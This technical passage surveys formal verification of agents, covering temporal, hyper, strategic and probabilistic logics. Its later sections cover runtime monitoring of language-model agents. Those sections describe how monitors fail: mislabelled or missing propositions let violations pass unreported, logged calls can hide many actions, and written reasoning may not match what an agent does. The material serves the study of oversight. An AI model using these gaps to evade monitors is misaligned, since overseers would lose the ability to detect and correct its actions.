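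*Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) shows that LTL can express every positional property that a finite automaton can recognise. A property is *positional* if an agent trying to enforce it can choose each move from the present state alone. LTL cannot express the sensor requirement, so the requirement is not positional. Indeed, a robot that reads the sensor only when it must has to remember whether the current step is even.

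### Which action caused a change

Suppose r is holding the parcel in one state and not in the next. The labels are the same whether r released the parcel or it slipped out of the gripper. The two cases differ only in the action on the transition, and LTL and CTL formulas cannot refer to actions.

One remedy is to store in each state the action that led to it. A state that the system can reach by either "release" or "slip" then becomes two states. With k action names, the number of states can grow by a factor of about k.

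In AJPF, the proposition A_a f means that the last action was agent a doing f. Only one action can be the last, so A_1 lift and A_2 lift are never true together, even if two robots lift a crate jointly. The proposition stays true until the next action, so dropping two parcels in a row produces the same truth values as dropping one.

This persistence can make a formula too easy to satisfy. For their unmanned aircraft with a 90% reliable radar, Dennis and colleagues used the formula "always, P(collision) implies eventually A_ua evade". In the part of the model they print, the danger disappears as soon as the aircraft evades. But if a second aircraft approached before the unmanned aircraft had done anything else, A_ua evade would still be true from the earlier manoeuvre, and the formula would hold even if the unmanned aircraft ignored the new danger.

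A bit e that flips with every evasive manoeuvre solves the problem. The requirement becomes "always, P(collision) implies ((e and eventually not e) or (not e and eventually e))", which can hold only if the aircraft evades again after the danger appears. Adding the bit at most doubles the number of states.

Another approach is to use a logic that refers to actions directly. In Hennessy–Milner logic, a formula can require that the system can perform action a and thereby reach a state where φ holds. De Nicola and Vaandrager (1990), in *Action versus state based logics for transition systems*, went further with ACTL, an action-based counterpart of CTL. (Other authors use the same abbreviation for CTL without the quantifier E.)

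A tool for ACTL can reuse an existing algorithm for CTL. De Nicola, Fantechi and colleagues, in *An action based framework for verifying logical and behavioural properties of concurrent systems*, built one around an existing CTL model checker. One way to translate a system for this purpose is to insert a state in the middle of each step and label it with the action. A system with 1,000 states and 5,000 steps then becomes one with 6,000 states and 10,000 steps, but checking time still grows linearly with the size of the system.

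*Three Logics for Branching Bisimulation* connects the two approaches more closely. It calls actions *silent* if an observer cannot see them. Two systems are *branching bisimilar* if they can match each other's visible actions and pass through equivalent states on the way. De Nicola and Vaandrager construct systems with labels on both states and steps, and prove that branching bisimilarity on these systems identifies exactly the same states as divergence-blind stuttering equivalence. A silent action therefore plays the same role as a step that leaves the label unchanged. An engineer can label either states or steps, whichever is more convenient, as long as the translation between them preserves the information in the labels.

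### Quantifying over beliefs

"Robot r never believes a falsehood" is a statement about all of r's beliefs, but AJPF allows only ground atoms in its formulas. If the set of possible beliefs is finite, the engineer can list them. With 3 robots and 25 cells, there are 75 location atoms, such as at(robot2, cell14). The requirement becomes the conjunction of 75 invariants of the form "always, B_r at(robot2, cell14) implies at(robot2, cell14)".

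This takes 150 propositions, one for each fact and one for the matching belief. They add no states, because the program already stores the beliefs and the environment already stores the positions, but they add time. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to generate the model of a satellite leader and SPIN to do the temporal check. Generation took 11 minutes 17 seconds with one proposition and 21 minutes 54 seconds with nine. If the time kept rising at that rate, 150 propositions would take about three and a half hours.

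Formulas also grow quickly when they involve several objects. A statement about three arbitrary cells has 25³ instances, or 15,625.

A tool that can do more than look up single atoms could use one proposition, "r has a false belief", and compute it by comparing r's belief base with the environment, because the comparison involves only one state. This would not work for "every order that r accepts is eventually delivered", because checking it requires following each order from one state to another. If one label contains "r has accepted some order" and a later label contains "some order has arrived", the labels do not show whether it is the same order.

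The engineer can write one formula for each of 20 known orders. But if new orders can keep arriving forever, each with its own number, no finite set of ground atoms can name them all, and the number of states may also be infinite.

### Agents with databases

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, study agents that work on shared business records, such as purchase orders and invoices. Each agent's local state is a database, as is the environment's state. Their logic adds the quantifiers "for all x" and "there exists x" to CTL with knowledge operators. The quantifiers range over the values that occur in the current state.

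The logic has no operator for stored beliefs, but a belief base can be a table in the agent's database. If r stores its location beliefs in a table called thinks_at, the requirement that they are never false becomes "A always, for all x and y, thinks_at(x,y) implies at(x,y)". The formula stays the same however many robots and cells there are.

In general, no algorithm can check such formulas. Belardinelli and colleagues show that a system of this kind can simulate any Turing machine, with the database as its tape. A model checker that always gave an answer could therefore decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

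The main restriction that makes checking possible is that the system must be *b-bounded*, meaning that no reachable state contains more than b distinct values. The system may still have infinitely many states, since different states can contain different values. For example, a warehouse can satisfy this condition while receiving new order numbers forever if it has at most ten open orders at a time and deletes completed ones, but not if its backlog can grow without limit.

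If the actions also treat all ordinary values alike, the precise order numbers do not matter, and a model checker can replace the infinite supply with a finite one and reuse old numbers. How many values it needs depends on the formula:

| Kind of formula | Number of values that is always enough |
|---|---|
| No variable carries over from one state to another | b + c + n |
| Variables may carry over | 2b + c + the larger of n and v |

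Here c is the number of constants (values that the program or the formula mentions by name), and v is the number of variables in the formula. The number n is the sum, over all agents, of the largest number of parameters that any of the agent's actions has.

Suppose b is 10, there are 5 constants, and each of three agents has actions with up to two parameters, so n is 6. The requirement about false beliefs compares two tables within a single state, so 21 values are enough. In "A always, for all x, accepted(x) implies A eventually delivered(x)", the variable x carries over to later states, and 31 values are enough, which allows for the values of two successive states at once.

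Formulas whose variables keep their values from one state to the next can distinguish systems that look the same state by state. In an example from Belardinelli and colleagues, each state contains a single number. One system counts up from 1, and the other alternates between 1 and 0. If the names of the values don't matter, every state of one system matches every state of the other, and so do the steps. Yet the formula "always, for all x, if x is in the current state, x never occurs again afterwards" is true of the first system and false of the second.

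To exclude such cases, Belardinelli and colleagues require systems to be *uniform*. In a uniform system, if an action can lead from one state to another, it can still do so after any consistent renaming of the values other than constants. The counting system is not uniform, because it can go from 1 to 2 but not from 1 to 7. For systems that are bounded and uniform, the finite version satisfies the same formulas as the original, including those whose variables carry over.

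Programmers get uniformity automatically if they define every action by a precondition and a postcondition in first-order logic over the database. Belardinelli and colleagues prove this for a general class of such programs. To check such a program, the engineer runs it on the finite set of values and uses ordinary model checking.

Uniformity rules out some ordinary programs. A program that lowers a battery level by one unit at each step depends on the actual numbers, so it is uniform only if every level is a constant. A bounded and uniform program that keeps creating orders cannot guarantee that it never reuses an order number, because it can check a new number only against those still in its database.

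The problem this method solves is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and the number of states can grow doubly exponentially. A single table with two columns and ten possible values for each has 100 possible rows, and therefore 2^100 (about 10^30) possible contents. Belardinelli and colleagues expect many practical cases to be feasible because the bound and the number of constants will usually be small. That seems right only if the program rules out nearly all of the possible contents, for example by giving each robot exactly one location.

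If there is no bound on the data, the engineer may still be able to find errors by picking a value for b, ignoring all states with more than b values, and searching for a run on which r comes to believe something false. Any such run also exists in the full system. If the search finds none, the engineer can increase b and try again, but no number of failed searches rules out a false belief in a larger state.

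## Properties that need more than labelled runs

Extra propositions can restore many of the distinctions that labels lose. They are of limited use when a requirement compares runs, or depends on which agent controls a step or how likely the step is. A graph of labelled states contains all the runs, but LTL tests each one separately. The graph has no information about control or probability.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

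Suppose robots bid for delivery jobs, and robot 2 can see a status light on robot 1. The light should not depend on robot 1's secret bid. In the smallest version, robot 1 bids high or low, and the light then stays on or off forever.

| System | Light after a high bid | Light after a low bid | Does the light reveal the bid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | on | on | no |
| Y | off | off | no |
| Z | on | off | yes |

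Z's high-bid run also occurs in X, and its low-bid run also occurs in Y. Any LTL formula that X and Y both satisfy therefore holds on every run of Z. So no LTL formula is true of both safe systems, X and Y, and false of Z, which leaks the bid.

Secrecy of this kind is a *hyperproperty*, a property of a set of runs as a whole. To express hyperproperties, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended LTL to HyperLTL. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over runs, and each atomic proposition carries the name of the run it refers to. The temporal operators move along all the named runs in step. With bid2 for "robot 2's own bid is high", the requirement becomes:

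for all runs π and π′, (bid2_π iff bid2_π′) implies always (light_π iff light_π′)

If robot 2 bids the same on both runs, it must see the same light at every moment. In system Z, where robot 2's bid never varies, the formula fails when π is the run with the high bid and π′ is the run with the low bid. The counterexample is a pair of runs, and neither run is wrong by itself.

CTL's path quantifiers don't help much. In a formula of the form "A A φ", the second quantifier replaces the path chosen by the first, so φ can never compare the two. CTL can still express the small example as "A next light or A next not light", but if the light could blink in arbitrary patterns, the formula would need a separate case for each pattern.

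A real auction has to announce a winner, which reveals something about the bids. Clarkson and colleagues discuss a similar case, a password checker that must reveal whether a password is correct. They compare only runs that agree on what the system is allowed to reveal. For the auction, this would add the clause "and the same robot wins on both runs" to the condition.

The formula is too strict if the light also flickers at random, because two runs can then differ for reasons unrelated to the bid. The weaker *generalised noninterference* requires that for all runs π and π′ there is a third run with the secret inputs of π and the visible behaviour of π′, so that any light pattern is compatible with any bid.

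An observation can be compatible with both bids but more likely under one of them. Suppose the light copies the bid a third of the time, and otherwise is on or off with equal probability. All four combinations of bid and light are possible, so the system passes. But if robot 2 initially thinks that high and low bids are equally likely, seeing the light on should raise its probability of a high bid to two thirds.

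The labels also limit what these formulas can detect. If robot 1 takes longer to respond after a high bid, the delay leaks information about the bid, but the formulas cannot detect this leak if no proposition records whether the robot has responded.

The time and memory needed to check a formula depend mainly on how it mixes "for all runs" with "for some run". If it uses only one kind, the model checker can run copies of the system side by side. For the secret bid it searches pairs of states, so a system with 1,000 states gives up to a million pairs. For a fixed formula of this type, the problem is in NLOGSPACE in the size of the system, so it can be solved in polynomial time. One switch between the two kinds, as in generalised noninterference, makes the problem PSPACE-hard, and each further switch can add another exponential. The 2014 prototype checked formulas with and without a switch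 on systems of up to 10 states, in about 10 seconds or less.

A separate problem is checking whether any system could satisfy a formula, which would reveal contradictory requirements. The title of *HyperLTL Satisfiability is Σ¹₁-complete* (2021) indicates that for HyperLTL this is much harder than the halting problem, so no tool can always detect such contradictions.

### Comparing runs and knowing facts

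Secrecy can also be a requirement about knowledge, for example that robot 2 never knows whether robot 1's bid is high. The knowledge operator already refers to other runs, since an agent with perfect recall knows p only if p holds on every run that has looked the same to it so far. This raises the question of whether HyperLTL makes the operator unnecessary.

Clarkson and colleagues prove that HyperLTL can express everything in a standard temporal logic of knowledge. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*. They study HyperCTL*, which is more expressive than HyperLTL and also allows run quantifiers after temporal operators. They prove that HyperCTL* and CTL* with knowledge operators can each express properties that the other cannot.

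The two results use different semantics. In the generalised semantics of the 2014 HyperLTL paper, a formula can introduce new propositions that the system does not constrain, and run quantifiers range over every possible assignment of truth values to them. Bozzelli and colleagues note that knowledge can be expressed under this semantics. Their theorem is about the ordinary semantics, in which quantifiers range only over the system's runs.

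An agent that observes only the passing of time eventually knows "not p" only if there is a single moment at which p is false on all runs. HyperCTL* cannot express this condition, because a formula can compare only a fixed number of runs, and a quantifier placed after "eventually" ranges only over runs that share the current run's past, which excludes those that branched off earlier. Conversely, knowledge operators cannot express that two runs differ on p at some moment and agree on p at every later one, because no knowledge formula can follow two runs at once.

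Bozzelli and colleagues combine the strengths of both logics by adding operators that refer to the past and a quantifier over all runs, whatever their history. The extended logic can also express what a group of agents would know if they pooled their observations, which matters if losing bidders might collude. Model checking remains decidable, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds its running time.

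### Who controls the next step

Three different systems can have the same graph, in which a state has two possible next states, labelled {win} and {lose}, each of which then repeats forever.

| What determines the next state | Agent 1 alone can ensure a win | Agent 2 alone can ensure a win | Together they can ensure a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's choice | yes | no | yes |
| Agent 2's choice | no | yes | yes |
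| Both choose heads or tails at once, and matching choices win | no | no | yes |

The three systems have identical labels and steps, so they satisfy the same LTL and CTL formulas. Adding a proposition for whose turn it is would distinguish the first two systems, but in the third it is nobody's turn.

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) adds to each state of the model the actions open to each agent and the next state for every combination of actions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true if the agents in group A have strategies that guarantee φ whatever the other agents do. In the table, "agent 1 alone can ensure a win" is the formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ next win. CTL's quantifiers are the two extreme cases, where "E next win" corresponds to a group containing every agent and "A next win" to a group containing none.

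The algorithm differs only slightly from the one for CTL. To check "⟨⟨A⟩⟩ eventually win", it starts with the set of states labelled "win" and works backwards. It repeatedly adds states where group A has a combination of actions that leads into the set whatever the other agents do, and it stops when it can add no more. The problem is PTIME-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time.

### Abilities that come from plans

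ATL quantifies over every physically possible strategy, but a BDI agent acts only through its plans. For example, a robot with wheels but no plan for driving cannot deliver anything. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, therefore define BDI-ATLES, in which each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ also specifies the plans and initial goals of some of the agents. Those agents may use only strategies that follow from their plans and goals, while the others may do anything physically possible.

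In their example, locations A, B and C lie in a row. A piece of gold is at C and the depot is at B. The agent starts at B and an opponent starts at A. The agent wins when it and the gold are both at B, which it can achieve by moving right, picking up the gold, moving left and dropping it. It has three sets of plans, for navigating, collecting and depositing. Without the collecting plans, it can no longer guarantee a win, and the opponent may get the gold.

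Comparing the two kinds of formula helps to locate the cause of a failure. If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true in plain ATL but false once the formula specifies the agents' plans and goals, the task is feasible and the program is inadequate. If both are false, reprogramming the agents cannot guarantee success.

Each BDI-ATLES plan has a condition, a single action and a purpose. An agent may use a plan only if the plan's condition holds and its purpose entails one of the agent's current goals. If no plan qualifies, the agent does nothing.

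Under this definition, one of the printed plans, "if at C, move left in order to be at B", can never serve a goal. The agent starts at B, so "at B" and everything it entails are true at the start, and the logic does not allow the agent to have a goal that is already true. For the agent to bring the gold home, the programmer would have to give the step a different purpose, such as "gold at B". Many BDI languages would handle this with a subgoal, but Yadav and Sardina leave subgoals for later work.

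The model checker also has to track which goals each agent still has. Two agents with five goals each can have up to 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of remaining goals, so each original state may become as many as 1,024 states. The algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of agents and goals.

The problem can again be solved in polynomial time with maintenance goals of the kind Yadav and Sardina consider, which an agent acts on whenever they are violated. The current state determines which of these goals are active, so nothing extra has to be remembered. The plan for returning to B would also work in this version, because the goal of being at B becomes active when the agent leaves.

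### Acting without seeing everything

BDI-ATLES assumes that every agent can see the whole state of the environment. Suppose instead that a robot reads whether a parcel should go left or right, and then drives to a junction that looks the same in both cases. In each case, some action leads to the correct address. The robot can guarantee delivery if it remembers what it read, but not if it remembers nothing, because then it has to choose the same action in both cases.

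In ATL, agents with complete information can enforce the same outcomes with or without memory, because they can choose each action from the current state alone. When their information is incomplete, a strategy with perfect recall can assign an action separately to each of infinitely many observation histories. Lomuscio and colleagues note that ATL model checking is undecidable in this case.

A good reason to restrict memory in BDI programs is that an agent's belief base should contain everything it knows about the world. Dastani and Jamroga give this reason in *Reasoning about Strategic Properties of Multi-Agent Programs*, which adapts ATL to a simplified version of the agent language 2APL and requires each agent to choose the same action whenever its beliefs, goals and plans are the same. The robot at the junction can act differently in its two situations if it has stored the address, because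 its beliefs then differ. If it has not stored the address, a proof that assumes it remembers would not apply to the program.

Beliefs in this framework can be false, and they affect what an agent can achieve. An agent can execute an action if it believes that the action's condition holds. If the corresponding condition in the environment does not hold, the environment stays the same, but the agent still updates its beliefs as the action prescribes. A robot that wrongly believes it is holding a parcel could therefore execute the delivery action, conclude that the job is done and move on. Checking the property in plain ATL with full information would miss this failure, because the robot's strategies could then depend on whether it really has the parcel.

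### How likely a run is

In the original model of the parcel robot r, each attempt to drop the parcel either succeeds or fails. Checking an LTL or CTL formula gives the same result whether an attempt succeeds half the time or one time in a hundred, because the graph is the same.

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) works on a graph in which every step has a probability and the probabilities of the steps out of each state add up to 1. It replaces CTL's path quantifiers with an operator P. The formula "P≥0.9 (φ)" is true in a state if the runs from that state satisfy φ with probability at least 0.9. Tools can also calculate the probability itself, written "P=? (φ)".

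If each drop succeeds with probability 0.5, the probability x that the parcel ever arrives satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.5x, so x is 1. The run on which every attempt fails has probability zero, so in PCTL the engineer doesn't need a fairness assumption to exclude it. PCTL formulas can also limit the number of steps. The probability of success within three attempts is 0.875, but it falls to about 0.03 if each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01.

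Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, fails but can be repeated with probability 0.4, and jams the gripper permanently with probability 0.1. The probability x that the parcel arrives then satisfies x = 0.5 + 0.4x, so x = 5/6. Model checkers solve systems of such equations, with one unknown per state, so checking takes polynomial time in the number of states.

### Unmanned aircraft with an unreliable sensor

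Dennis and colleagues used the PCTL model checker PRISM to study their unmanned aircraft, whose radar detects a danger with probability 0.9. The probabilities come from the Java code that simulates the environment, not from the BDI program. AJPF explores both outcomes of a radar reading and attaches their probabilities to the corresponding steps before it exports the model.

The first program has three plans and produces a model with 16 states. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that, whenever a collision threatens, the aircraft eventually evades it. The second program has 22 plans and two agents, the aircraft and air traffic control. The aircraft has to obtain clearance to taxi, line up on the runway and take off before it meets any danger. PRISM again calculated a probability of 0.9.

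The 0.9 in the answer is the value that the programmers gave the radar. Dennis and colleagues reasonably treat this agreement as a check on their translation, but it shows little about how safe a real flight would be. On a flight with three independent dangers and one radar reading for each, the probability of evading all three would be 0.9³, or about 0.73.

With AJPF alone, they checked that if the aircraft believes a collision is coming, it eventually evades. The printed formula lacks "always", so it applies only to the first state. It is vacuously true there, because the aircraft has not yet perceived anything and so does not believe a collision is coming. With "always" in front, the formula would test whether all the unreliability comes from the radar rather than from the agent's decisions.

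Larger versions of the second program had up to 408 states. AJPF took 1 second to generate the smallest model and 19 seconds to generate the largest, while PRISM took 1.3 seconds in every case, most of it fixed overhead.

### Degrees of belief

In these studies, the aircraft either believes that a collision is coming or does not. The result of 0.9 is the probability that it forms this belief and acts on it, not the probability that the aircraft assigns to a collision.

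Each robot drops a parcel once, and the drop succeeds with probability 0.9. The first robot has a perfect sensor. The second has no sensor, but it knows how reliable its gripper is.

| | Robot with a sensor | Robot without a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief that the parcel arrived, after a success | 1 | 0.9 |
| Degree of belief that the parcel arrived, after a failure | 0 | 0.9 |
| "With probability at least 0.9, the robot becomes certain that the parcel arrived" | true | false |
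| "With probability 1, the robot believes to degree at least 0.9 that the parcel arrived" | false | true |

If the labels contain only the proposition d, both systems have the same states, steps and probabilities, so every PCTL formula has the same truth value in both. If each robot drives off once its degree of belief reaches 0.9, the first robot leaves only after delivering the parcel, while the second always leaves and still has the parcel one time in ten.

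*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) presents a logic called PRTL* that can express both statements. It extends PCTL*, a more expressive relative of PCTL, with goals, intentions, degrees of belief and trust. An agent remembers all its observations, assigns a probability to each history that could have produced them, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Its degree of belief in φ is the average probability of φ over those histories, weighted by the probability of each history.

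Their example is a game between Alice, who has 10 dollars, and Bob, who has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he turns the total into 40 dollars and then either keeps it all or gives her half. Alice is either "active", investing with probability 0.9, or "passive", investing with probability 0.3. Bob cannot see which she is, but initially believes she is active with probability 2/3.

If Alice invests, the probability that she is active and invested is 2/3 × 0.9, or 0.6, and the probability that she is passive and invested is 1/3 × 0.3, or 0.1. Bob's degree of belief that she is active therefore rises from 2/3 to 0.6/0.7, or 6/7. Bob may be an "investor", who shares if this degree of belief is above 0.7, or an "opportunist", who never shares. An investor therefore shares the money at 6/7, though he would have kept it at 2/3.

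### Belief and trust

Huang and colleagues also define two forms of trust. *Competence trust* measures whether another agent could bring about a result if it adopted the most suitable of its allowed intentions. *Disposition trust* is based on the worst intention the other agent might actually adopt. After Alice has invested, she considers Bob equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist, and the definitions give three different numbers.

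| Attitude | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's competence trust that Bob will share | 1 | Either type of Bob is able to share |
| Alice's disposition trust that Bob will share | 1/2 | An investor will share and an opportunist will not |
| Alice's belief that Bob will share | 3/8 | Alice thinks that an investor shares with probability only 3/4 |

Alice's disposition trust is higher than her belief because its definition uses Bob's actual strategy, which she cannot observe. This is odd for a measure of her subjective trust. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the objection and describe an alternative that uses Alice's own expectations about Bob. It would give 3/8 in this example, the same as her belief.

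### What can be decided about degrees of belief

Model checking PRTL* is undecidable in general, even with a single agent, no nested beliefs and no link between the agent's beliefs and its goals or intentions. No algorithm can decide, for every system, whether some run raises an agent's degree of belief in p to a given threshold. Even a system with few states can produce infinitely many degrees of belief, because new observations can keep producing new ones. The proof shows that an algorithm for this question could also decide whether some input makes a given probabilistic automaton accept with at least a given probability, which is known to be undecidable.

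Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions that are decidable.

| Version | What it can express | Main restrictions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Beliefs and trust within a fixed number of steps | No "until" or "always"; limited nesting of beliefs | In EXPTIME and PSPACE-hard |
| PRTL₁* | Long-run properties of one agent's beliefs | No nested beliefs; no beliefs inside P; whether a belief formula holds may depend only on which states the agent considers possible, not on their exact probabilities | PSPACE-complete |
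| PQRTL₁* | Whenever φ holds, the agent becomes certain of φ with a given probability | φ must stay true once it is true; only certainty counts | Polynomial time |

With the polynomial version, an engineer can check that whenever the parcel has arrived, the robot will, with probability at least 0.9, eventually be certain of it. This works because a delivered parcel stays delivered. The polynomial version doesn't cover a rule that lets the robot drive off at a degree of belief of 0.9, because that threshold is below certainty. BPRTL* allows such thresholds, so an engineer can use it to test the rule over a fixed number of steps. Huang and colleagues propose building a model checker for this version first, because they consider the restrictions on the other two too strong to be practical.

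## Whether the labels describe the agent correctly

A proof about labels applies to an agent only if the labelling function describes that agent correctly, and the model checker cannot test whether it does. Even an engineer who can read the whole agent program and the labelling rule has to rely on three assumptions.

### Three assumptions about a programmed agent

The rover in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings at waypoints. A software module processes the raw sensor data, and a BDI agent interprets the result as beliefs. On the way from waypoint A to waypoint B, the agent comes to believe there is an obstacle ahead, so it drives to waypoint C instead. Suppose an engineer has used AJPF to verify that whenever the rover believes there is an obstacle on its route, it eventually diverts.

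This result matters only if the belief base plays the role of belief, meaning that the rover acts on what is stored there. Computational grounding guarantees that "B obstacle" matches an entry in memory, but not that the entry affects the rover's behaviour. BDI interpreters consult the belief base when they choose plans, so a belief that appears in a plan's condition usually does affect behaviour. But a programmer may also have written a fast steering routine that reads the scanner directly and ignores the belief base. The engineer can check for such a bypass by adding or deleting the belief by hand and seeing whether the rover's choice changes.

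The engineer also assumes that the predicate's name fits what the sensors detect. If somebody replaced the word "obstacle" with "p17" throughout the program, the formula and the environment model, AJPF would give the same result. The proof therefore cannot show that the scanner's signal corresponds to things the rover could hit. The scanner might register steam as an obstacle and miss a sheet of glass. In the rover's architecture, an operator can ask why the rover diverted and receive a picture of the supposed obstacle. This lets the operator catch false obstacles but not missed ones, because the rover doesn't divert for obstacles it misses.

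The last assumption is that the environment model covers everything that can happen. If the Java code that supplies percepts never blocks the routes to B and C at the same time, the rover passes verification even if it has no plan for that situation. All the labels can be correct even then, as they were when vGOAL's interpreter allowed an order of events that the model left out. Engineers can record percepts in real trials and check whether the model could have produced each sequence. Any sequence it could not have produced proves that the model has a gap, but this check can't rule out gaps in situations that the trials didn't include.

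Verifying an agent relative to its beliefs leaves the second assumption to whoever tests the sensors. It still depends on the other two.

### Agents without a belief base

A *language model* is a neural network trained to continue text. In a language-model agent, the model chooses the actions, typically by writing calls to tools such as a search engine or a payment system. Internally, the model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and no part of them is labelled as a belief or a goal.

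Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, maps the BDI concepts onto such agents. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and tool calls. Agiollo and Omicini note that many of these agents keep a textual description of the world, which software could translate into a belief base. These mappings suggest where an engineer could look for an agent's beliefs and goals. A BDI interpreter largely ensures that the stored data play the role of belief, but for these agents that assumption needs evidence. The memory file may contain "the customer has paid" without affecting the model's output, or the model may rely on something it learned in training that is not in the file.

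*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a labelling function for these agents that takes the whole sequence of inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of propositions that are true. It needs the whole sequence because one output may show only part of what matters. For example, "the customer has paid" may be true because of a message forty steps earlier.

Since these histories can grow without limit, engineers usually check one run at a time, either as it happens or afterwards from a log. Such *monitoring* does not cover runs that have not occurred. Exhaustive checks are still possible when the agent must follow a finite workflow defined in advance.

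There are four main sources of labels. For the proposition "the agent believes the customer has paid", they work as follows.

| Source | What makes the proposition true | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logged actions and tool calls | The payment system has told the agent that the customer paid | The agent overlooked the message |
| A second model | Another language model reads the log and answers "yes" | The second model misread the log |
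| Written reasoning | The agent has written that the customer paid | The agent writes one thing and acts on another |
| A probe | A classifier detects the belief in the agent's activations | The classifier has learned to detect something else |

### Logged actions and tool calls

Ordinary code can compute labels from a log. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), propositions can compare a limit with a number from the session, such as the count of tool calls so far or an argument the agent has passed. An engineer could define a proposition that is true when a refund exceeds $100. The formulas use a version of LTL for finite runs, so "eventually paid" is false if the session ends without a payment. *LogicGuard* (2025) generates most of its propositions automatically for a simulated robot. For example, when the robot holds an object, a rule adds the proposition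 that the object is in its hand. People write the propositions that describe the goal.

In Nowaczyk's design, a gateway checks the form and permissions of each tool call before executing it, and a permanent log records the call. The label "the agent requested a refund" is therefore very reliable, but "the customer received a refund" is less so, because the payment system may return "success" when it has only queued the request. The log can also miss actions taken within a logged call. If the agent can run its own programs, one logged call to run a program might send fifty emails, and a rule that counts calls to the email tool would count none of them.

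*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. It defines a safety property as a temporal formula over propositions derived from the agent's actions and states, which makes logs the natural source of labels. In one study of a household agent, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. This figure measures the whole monitoring system, so it does not show how many of the remaining unsafe actions resulted from wrong labels.

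According to the survey, the main bottleneck comes earlier, in turning requirements into formal language. On one benchmark, language models translated plain English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems by their relevant facts and the conditions and effects of each action. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A translation can have correct syntax but omit a condition, such as that a truck must be at the dock before anyone can load it. Correct labels do not help if the engineer compares them with the wrong requirement or the wrong model.

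These numbers could change a great deal. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest of four certainty ratings to seven of their nine main findings, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible papers that the first search should have caught.

### A second model as labeller

A language model can decide whether an agent "warmly greeted the customer", which is difficult to do with fixed rules. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label each step and leave the temporal reasoning to a separate program. After every step, this program rewrites the LTL formula to describe what the rest of the run must satisfy. It reports "violated" or "satisfied" once no continuation could change the verdict. Alamdari and colleagues prove that these verdicts are correct if the labeller never assigns a false proposition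 and never omits a relevant true one.

The study tested imperfect labellers on logs from agents in three simulated environments: a truck delivering packages, a cooking game and a set of school science experiments. The agents were told to follow rules such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". The correct labels came from code that reads the true state of each environment. The study treats these rule-based labels as correct by definition, so it gives no error rate for them.

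Six models labelled individual propositions with 98% or 99% accuracy in the science environment. In the cooking game, the small model Qwen-7B reached 87% and the other five reached 98% or 99%. In the truck environment, all six scored between 77% and 79%, so a stronger model may not help there. These scores are probably lower because whether a loading area is free depends on every earlier loading and unloading, while the printed prompt covers only whether the current action satisfies the proposition.

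Even so, small labellers combined with the temporal program detected violations better than the largest models did when judging whole logs directly. Giving the judging models the correct labels did not reliably improve their performance, which suggests that much of their difficulty came from temporal reasoning. In a separate test on artificial logs, smaller models had to decide whether one event ever followed another. Their accuracy began to fall when the two events were about ten steps apart.

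All the propositions in this study describe actions or facts about the environment. Researchers can check such labels against the simulator's state, but no simulator records whether the agent believes the customer has paid. The 98% figure therefore does not apply to labels about beliefs.

### How label errors add up

Suppose a labeller has a 1% chance of mislabelling each state, independently of the others. The probability that it labels 100 states correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one error is about 63%.

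| Error rate per state | 10 states | 100 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

If a formula uses five propositions and each has its own 1% error rate, the figure for 100 states rises to over 99%.

The harm a labelling error does depends on the form of the requirement. Suppose p is never true in a run of 100 states, but a labeller wrongly adds it to each state with an independent probability of 1%. "Always not p" then raises a false alarm with probability 63%, and "eventually p" wrongly passes with the same probability. The false pass is worse if p means "the agent has paid the invoice", because nobody investigates a pass.

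A single error can also affect the rest of a run. Under the rule "no shipping until the customer has paid", one false "paid" label causes the monitor to mark the formula as permanently satisfied. The agent could then ship every later item unpaid without the monitor reporting a violation. Alamdari and colleagues offer a monitor that restarts after each verdict, partly because labels contain mistakes. An engineer can then count violations over time instead of relying on a single permanent verdict.

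Another remedy is to raise an alarm only after two positive labels in a row. If the errors are independent, this cuts the probability of a false alarm over 100 states from 63% to about 1%, but the monitor then misses nearly every violation that lasts for only one state.

The assumption that labelling errors are independent may also be wrong. If the labeller mislabels the same unusual situation every time, requiring two positive labels doesn't help, and most runs contain no errors while a few contain many.

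An exhaustive model checker visits every reachable state, so even a low rate of labelling errors can affect its result. A 1% error rate would mislabel about 457 of the 45,743 states in the largest vGOAL warehouse system. If the labeller wrongly adds a forbidden proposition to any state, the invariant check fails, and the engineer can find the mistake by reading the counterexample. But if the labeller omits the proposition from the only state that violates the invariant, the model checker wrongly reports that the invariant holds.

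### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this reasoning for beliefs and plans. The text may reveal what an agent is about to do, which a log of past actions cannot. However, training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

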